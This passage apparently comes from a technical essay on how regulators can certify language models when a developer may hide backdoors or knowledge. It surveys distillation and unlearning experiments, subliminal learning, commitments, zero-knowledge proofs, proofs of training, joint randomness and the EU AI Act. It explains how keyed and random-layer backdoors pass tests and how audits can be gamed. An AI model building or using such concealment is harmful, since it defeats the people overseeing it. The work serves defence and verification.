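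The strongest form of canonicalisation also works for hidden knowledge. If a global mitigator's output is distributed almost exactly like a clean model, a manual that was present only in the suspect model has a negligible probability of being in the output. This follows from the definition, and it holds even for an extractor with unlimited computing power and the developer's key. But global mitigators exist for functions like small decision trees, and nobody has proved anything comparable for language.

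A local mitigator offers much less protection, because the suspect model keeps running behind it and anyone who steals the weights gets everything in them. Its answers can also leak information. In the basic linear method, the developer can control where an answer falls within its margin of error δ, so the last digits could carry a message. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a partial remedy that adds a random offset to each answer and rounds it to a multiple of βδ. The choice of suspect model can then shift the distribution of an answer by at most about 1/β, but the margin of error grows to (1 + β)δ. With β = 100, the shift is at most about 1 percent and the margin is 101 times as wide.

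### Teaching a fresh network

The nearest equivalent for language models is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's replies to harmless prompts, hidden content can reach it only through those replies.

For a manual locked behind a signature check, we can prove that almost nothing gets through. This is an inference from the signature construction, and none of the papers on backdoors states it. Suppose that the planted model agrees with some clean model on every prompt without a valid signature, and that the clean model lacks the manual. A defender without the signing key writes the prompts and trains a student on the replies. Let q be the probability that at least one prompt contains a valid signature. If none does, the replies are exactly those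 the clean model would have given, and so the student is the one the clean model would have produced. Hence, for every extractor E,

Pr[E gets the manual from the planted model's student] ≤ Pr[E gets it from the clean model's student] + q.

The reduction that bounds testers of the signature backdoor also limits q to at most about 4 in 10¹⁵ with the figures used earlier. The bound holds even for the developer, because the student has no locked branch for the signing key to open. It also holds for the obfuscated models of Kalavasis and colleagues, so even a manual that no efficient examiner could find in the weights does not pass to the student.

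The argument depends on the defender controlling the procedure, because a developer who could influence the prompts could include signed ones, and one who ran the training could put the manual back. The argument also depends on the planted model matching a clean one on ordinary prompts. A model with a carefully built lock does match, but a model whose developer tried to unlearn something and only suppressed it often doesn't.

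### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained language models with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on English alone. In a parallel experiment, the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested relearning by training each model on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the best performance any of these attacks recovered.

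The original model first learned to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. It still relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitating models gave nearly the same answers, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from what remained in the original model's weights.

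Developers have no oracle to copy, so the researchers next applied three standard unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each result into a new student. The students relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the least successful method produced a less resistant student. That student's teacher had 62 percent accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8 percent on the skills to lose, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the teacher from the best method.

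Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) · teacher's weights + αβ · random noise.

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. A larger α made the student more resistant to relearning, but it then needed more computation to recover its other skills. At the strongest setting it matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Only 0.01 percent of the training data had to be labeled as material to keep or remove, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

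Lee and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, on the WMDP benchmark, whose questions stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between removing and keeping knowledge. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 percent of the original training corpus.

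Distillation from a random network doesn't help much. *RULER* (2026) examined Bad Teacher, a method that trains a student to imitate a randomly initialised network on the records it should forget. The student passed tests of its outputs regardless of what share of the data it had to forget, but statistically significant traces of the records remained in its internal representations.

### What ordinary replies can pass on

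A model can pick up traits from another model's replies even when the replies look harmless, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other studies have found the same kind of transfer for capabilities and backdoors. If ordinary replies can pass on a backdoor, screening them for dangerous content isn't enough to keep it out of the student.

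The effect seems to depend on a shared starting point. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of adjusting all of them. On either account, a student that starts from its own random weights and trains all of them should be much less exposed. Nobody has proved that such a student is safe from a developer who designs the teacher's ordinary replies to carry hidden content.

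A damaged copy of the teacher is a riskier starting point. In the Gemma experiment, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so the student began with the teacher's weights, each shrunk by a quarter. This damage may be enough when the developer is honest, as in their experiments. But a threshold gate compares a weighted sum with a cutoff, and shrinking the weights and the cutoff by the same factor doesn't change the result. A signature check built from such gates would still work after the shrinking, and distillation on unsigned prompts would provide no training signal to change its weights. A defender who suspects bad faith therefore has to train a student from scratch.

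## What can a regulator certify when the developer may be lying?

Distilling a suspect model into a fresh network sidesteps the question of what the suspect model contains. A regulator who instead has to approve the model as submitted must put something about it in writing. There are four plausible certificates:

- Test report: named tests, run with a stated budget, failed to extract the knowledge.
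- Provenance certificate: these weights came from this procedure, this data and these random numbers.
- Outsider certificate: nobody without a key can extract the knowledge.
- Absence certificate: the knowledge is not in the model.

To issue a test report, a regulator needs only the access that the tests require. The report is true if the examiners ran the tests as described on the model that people will actually use. Even then, someone with the backdoor key could extract the knowledge with one prompt, because a model with a signature backdoor passes any efficient black-box test almost as often as a model without one. Still, if the report states that specialists with access to every weight and 10,000 hours of processor time failed to extract the knowledge, a thief with less time, less skill and no key will probably fail too.

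An outsider certificate covers every efficient extractor that lacks the key, including methods nobody has invented yet. Nobody knows how to prove such a statement about ordinary weights. A developer who built a cryptographic lock could prove it by disclosing the lock and its security reduction, so the models that can be certified this way are mostly ones that contain the knowledge. A company might legitimately and openly lock its model's virology help so that only vetted laboratories can use it, and the regulator would then want this certificate, along with rules on who holds the key. If the lock is a plain signature check, the certificate holds only while the weights stay secret, since anyone who has them can bypass the check.

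Only the absence certificate is false whenever a key holder can extract the knowledge. It needs careful wording, because somebody who already has a manual can "extract" it from any model. One solution is to limit the extractor's side information to far fewer bits than the knowledge itself. A 128-bit key can't contain a manual of 2.4 million bits, so if somebody extracts the manual using only the key, the rest came from the model. This works for manuals but not for a short fact, which might fit inside the side information.

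| Certificate | What the examiner needs | Main assumption | Can it be true while a key holder extracts the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | The access that the tests use | The tested model is the one in use | Yes |
| Provenance certificate | Code, data and a proof or replay of training | The proof or replay system is sound | Yes, if the data or the procedure planted the knowledge |
| Outsider certificate | The design of the lock and a security proof | Certain problems are hard and the key stays secret | Yes, by design |
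| Absence certificate | Control over how the model is made, or a freshly trained student | A clean model would lack the knowledge | No |

### Committing to a model before seeing the questions

A test report is of little use if the developer can swap the model afterwards. Cryptographers prevent this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer feeds the model h and a random string ρ into a public function and publishes the short result, com = Commit(h; ρ). To open the commitment later, the developer reveals h and ρ, and anyone can rerun the function and compare the results. A good scheme is binding, meaning that no developer with feasible computing power can open the same commitment to a second model. It is also hiding, meaning that the commitment reveals nothing about the model. Hiding requires the random string, because without it anyone who guessed the model could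 check the guess by running the function on it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince an examiner that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. Suppose a developer claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The two parties repeat these steps:

1. The developer shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every region.
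2. The examiner picks a border.
3. The developer opens the two commitments on either side of it, and the examiner checks that the colours differ.

The examiner sees only two different random colours each time and learns nothing about how the rest of the map is coloured. If the claim is false, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the examiner has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding it each round, so a false claim survives 1,000 rounds with a probability of at most about 4 in 100,000. Cryptographers can turn any claim that an efficient program could check, given the right evidence, into a colouring problem like this one. Practical systems use much faster algebraic methods.

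*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to the scores of language models. The examiner chooses a scoring rule and a passing range, the developer commits to the weights, and the examiner picks the test texts only after that. The developer then proves that the committed weights produce the reported score, without revealing them to the examiner. For a 512-token text, the paper gives proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes under half a second.

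These times are sums of separately measured components, some interpolated, so a complete system could be slower. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 prompts would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers, and a regulator would have to ensure that users get the same copy. An examiner who sees only proofs can't fine-tune or edit the model, which rules out some of the best ways of extracting hidden knowledge.

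### A valid proof about a bad model

A certificate can mislead even when the cryptography behind it works. In an experiment in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a model passed an audit with over 99 percent accuracy, then got less than 30 percent right on fresh examples from the same source. The proof was valid because the committed model had scored that well on the audit data, but the developer had known that data before committing to the model. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the problem. Most of the paper's experiments used decision trees, and its results for neural networks are preliminary.

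Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six offered no protection against this failure. The papers on the other three don't give enough detail to tell, but they describe audits on public datasets, which would leave the schemes exposed.

Their remedy is to draw fresh audit data after the developer has committed to the model, so that the data is independent of the model. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of fresh examples and δ a margin. The examiner passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is at most t then fails with probability at most

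2e^(−2nδ²),

and a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 2 percentage points, that probability is about 0.07 percent. A model that passes with t = 5 percent therefore almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 9 percent.

A model with a keyed backdoor would still pass an accuracy audit on independent data. Goldwasser and colleagues note that inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in the data, so the backdoored model scores practically the same on fresh examples as a clean one. Independent data keeps the developer from knowing the test questions in advance, but a keyed backdoor doesn't depend on knowing them. The accuracy certificate is true, but it doesn't cover inputs that somebody prepares with the key.

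Checks on unlearning are also unreliable against dishonest providers. Xue and colleagues report weaknesses that let a provider pass the check while secretly keeping the data.

### Proving how the weights were made

A provenance certificate needs evidence about training itself. In a proof of training, the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves in zero knowledge that the declared program produced those weights from that data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the proof for each training step covers running the model on the data, computing the gradient and updating the weights. The developer can then fold these proofs into a single certificate.

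Proving a full training run is slow because training has so many steps. Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image network with 10.1 million weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives 22 minutes per step for the same kind of network. Even at 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

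Newer systems are faster but still far from handling large-scale training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a time of less than a second per update at 10 million weights for zkDL, a system published in 2025. If the time grew in proportion to model size, 2 billion weights could take up to 200 seconds per update. Another option is to prove only a later round of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, as LoRA does. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists VeriLoRA, a 2026 system for this purpose, at 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to VeriLoRA's developers. A thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours, and the proof would not cover the training of the underlying model.

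Liu and Sharma's system checks training by replaying a random 1 percent of the steps rather than proving every one. It also records each update in a signed chain, with short fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after the update. The model's fingerprint after one step has to match its fingerprint before the next, which exposes changes made between steps. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma describe this as the first practical demonstration of its kind at a scale of billions of weights.

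In experiments that spread the tampering evenly over the run, the system caught every meaningful amount of altered data with near certainty. Random replay is much weaker against rare tampering. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, k false steps all escape replay with probability 0.99^k, which is about 5 percent for 300 steps but 99 percent for one. To have a 95 percent chance of replaying one particular step, the examiner would have to replay 95 percent of the run, which takes nearly as much computation as training the model again.

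The replays run on the developer's own machines, so the examiner has to trust the program that supervises them. For their security proof, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic proof system protects this program. Their fast version obfuscates it instead, on the stated engineering assumption that the developer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or alter it undetected. This assumption is reasonable if the developer is merely careless, but a bad-faith developer could attack the obfuscated program on a machine it controls, and no general theorem guarantees that the obfuscation will hold.

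Replay also requires the same step to give the same result twice. Different processors can round and add numbers slightly differently, so honest runs may not match exactly. An examiner can tolerate small differences, but *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) points out that a dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* instead controls the variation between processors.

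### Who draws the random numbers

Even a flawless proof of training doesn't rule out random-layer backdoors, such as the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, because they tamper only with the random numbers. Liu and Sharma's system gives the examiner the full starting weights, but that wouldn't expose such a backdoor, because the tampered weights also look random.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the randomness used in training. In the simplest, the examiner sends the developer a short random seed, which a public generator stretches into all the random numbers that training needs. The developer must fix the program and the data first, because a developer who knew the seed in advance could choose the data to suit it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* derives its seeds from the latest block of a public blockchain, which nobody can predict reliably. A corrupt examiner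 who supplied the starting weights instead of a seed could plant a secret direction in them and keep the key.

The developer could also prove that it sampled the numbers properly. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this option without giving a method. The developer might prove that the weights are the output of a public hash function applied to a short seed. It could try many seeds, but each would have only a tiny chance of producing weights that fit a key it had chosen beforehand. The hash function would also have to be free of hidden weaknesses, which is a real concern given the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator.

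The third option is for several parties to toss coins jointly:

1. Each party chooses a random string and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are public, every party opens its own.
3. Everyone combines the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number of strings have a 1 and 0 elsewhere.

For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one party chooses its string at random and keeps it secret until the second step, the result is random whatever the others chose. Without the commitments, the last party to announce its string could pick one that produced any result it wanted. A party can still refuse to open its commitment after seeing the other strings, so the rules must specify what happens then, such as starting again without that party. A regulator, a university and the developer could produce a seed this way in seconds, and none of them could control it without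 the cooperation of the other two.

### What a verified run leaves open

Suppose a regulator has a sound proof that the declared program ran on the committed data, and a seed that several parties drew jointly. If the program is an ordinary training method, the developer can't have added a signature check to the finished weights, tampered with a random layer or inserted an obfuscated module. This rules out the backdoor constructions compared earlier, so the developer can no longer rely on their proofs of undetectability. The developer can still influence the model through its choice of data and program.

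Luck and colleagues stress that proofs of training leave the choice of data to the provider. They suggest that each person in the dataset could sign their own records, so that the provider couldn't invent or duplicate any. They leave to future work an efficient version that is also secure against other kinds of forged data. Signing might suit a hospital's patient records, but nobody could collect signatures for billions of web pages.

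A regulator can at least ask questions about data the developer has committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, in which the provider commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a function of their choice. This could be a filter for texts about dangerous viruses, but it would find only the texts it recognises. Liu and Sharma's system can confirm that a particular text was not in the data if the examiner has access to both the data and the model. It compares hashes of the texts, so it would probably miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase, and confirming that a document is absent doesn't establish that the information in it is absent too.

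A proof that a training program ran correctly doesn't show that the program is harmless, and developers of large language models design their own training methods. But people can read a training program, which they can't do with billions of weights, and a regulator could insist on a short program made of familiar parts. A developer that considers its training method a trade secret would rather keep the program hidden and give a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly, but then the regulator couldn't read it.

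Even if the developer is honest, a provenance certificate doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because a capable model may infer the contents of a removed document from permitted ones. The regulator therefore still needs extraction tests. These tests are more informative after a verified training run, because nobody could have added a cryptographic lock, so ordinary prompting and further training are more likely to reveal any remaining knowledge.

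A regulator could then truthfully sign a certificate along these lines. A team with every weight and 10,000 hours of processor time tried the listed methods and did not extract the listed knowledge in 10,000 attempts. The weights are the output of a named program run on a committed dataset, using a seed that three named bodies drew after the developer had fixed the program and dataset. The certificate does not cover extraction by anyone who knows a secret that the developer taught the model through its training data.

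### What the law lets examiners see

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

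API access is black-box access, so on its own it supports only a test report. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include the weights, but Article 92 doesn't name them. Goldwasser and colleagues treat a network's weights as its code, but a developer's lawyers might dispute that they are source code. White-box access would allow fine-tuning and editing, which catch careless developers far more reliably than questioning the model does. The training program is source code in the usual sense, and it matters for a provenance certificate.

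These powers mostly apply to models that already exist. The Act doesn't require developers to commit to their data and program before training, or to let anyone else supply the random numbers. An examiner who arrives afterwards can read the starting weights but can't establish that they came from fair coin tosses. A regulator who wants certified randomness would have to get the developer's cooperation before training began.

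### When no test can decide

A developer who lies about a model can leave evidence outside its weights. Someone had to choose the backdoor's key, write the code that used it and decide who would receive it. The cryptography that hides the backdoor in the model doesn't hide these steps from an inspector who reads emails and old versions of the code, or from a colleague who noticed something odd. Inspections and whistleblower protections can therefore produce evidence that no analysis of the model can provide. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

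The argument is strongest for large secrets. Hiding a manual and selling access to it would involve writers, engineers and customers, any of whom could talk. If ten people each had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing the secret every year, the chance of it lasting five years would be only about 8 percent. But one engineer could replace the random numbers for a single layer, and might need no help and leave little to find. Human evidence is likely to be scarce for the random-layer backdoors, which are also the hardest to detect by technical means.

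Inspectors have similar trouble with a careful developer. They can find a key only if somebody stored it where they look, and a 128-bit key fits on a scrap of paper, so failing to find one isn't evidence that none exists. The Volkswagen case is only partly encouraging. Researchers exposed the excess emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads, where the cheating took place on every journey, but testing a model on ordinary prompts would miss a keyed backdoor because the backdoor does nothing on them.

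Liability doesn't depend on finding the backdoor in advance. A developer that has to pay for the harm a hidden payload causes has a reason not to plant one, and to guard against employees and suppliers who might. The regulator could also require a senior manager to sign a statement that the company holds no key. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction leaves an honest developer with no technical way to prove this, but courts are used to deciding whether someone lied in a signed statement. After an incident, a recovered prompt with a valid cryptographic signature would be strong evidence.

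The deterrent can be weak, however. Suppose a payload causes harm of H, the developer's assets are worth W, and a court traces the harm to the developer with probability q. The developer's expected payment is

q · min(H, W).

If the harm is 100 billion euros, the developer is worth 10 billion and q is 10 percent, the expected payment is 1 billion, or 1 percent of the harm. Criminal penalties would strengthen the deterrent, but only if the courts can reach the people responsible. Liability also comes too late to prevent the first disaster, and a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

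Relying on accusations also puts honest developers at risk. A former employee with a grudge could claim that a company keeps a backdoor key. If the company trained its model without joint randomness or a verified record, it might be impossible to clear the company by testing the weights. Honest developers therefore have a reason to accept certified training even if the law doesn't require it.
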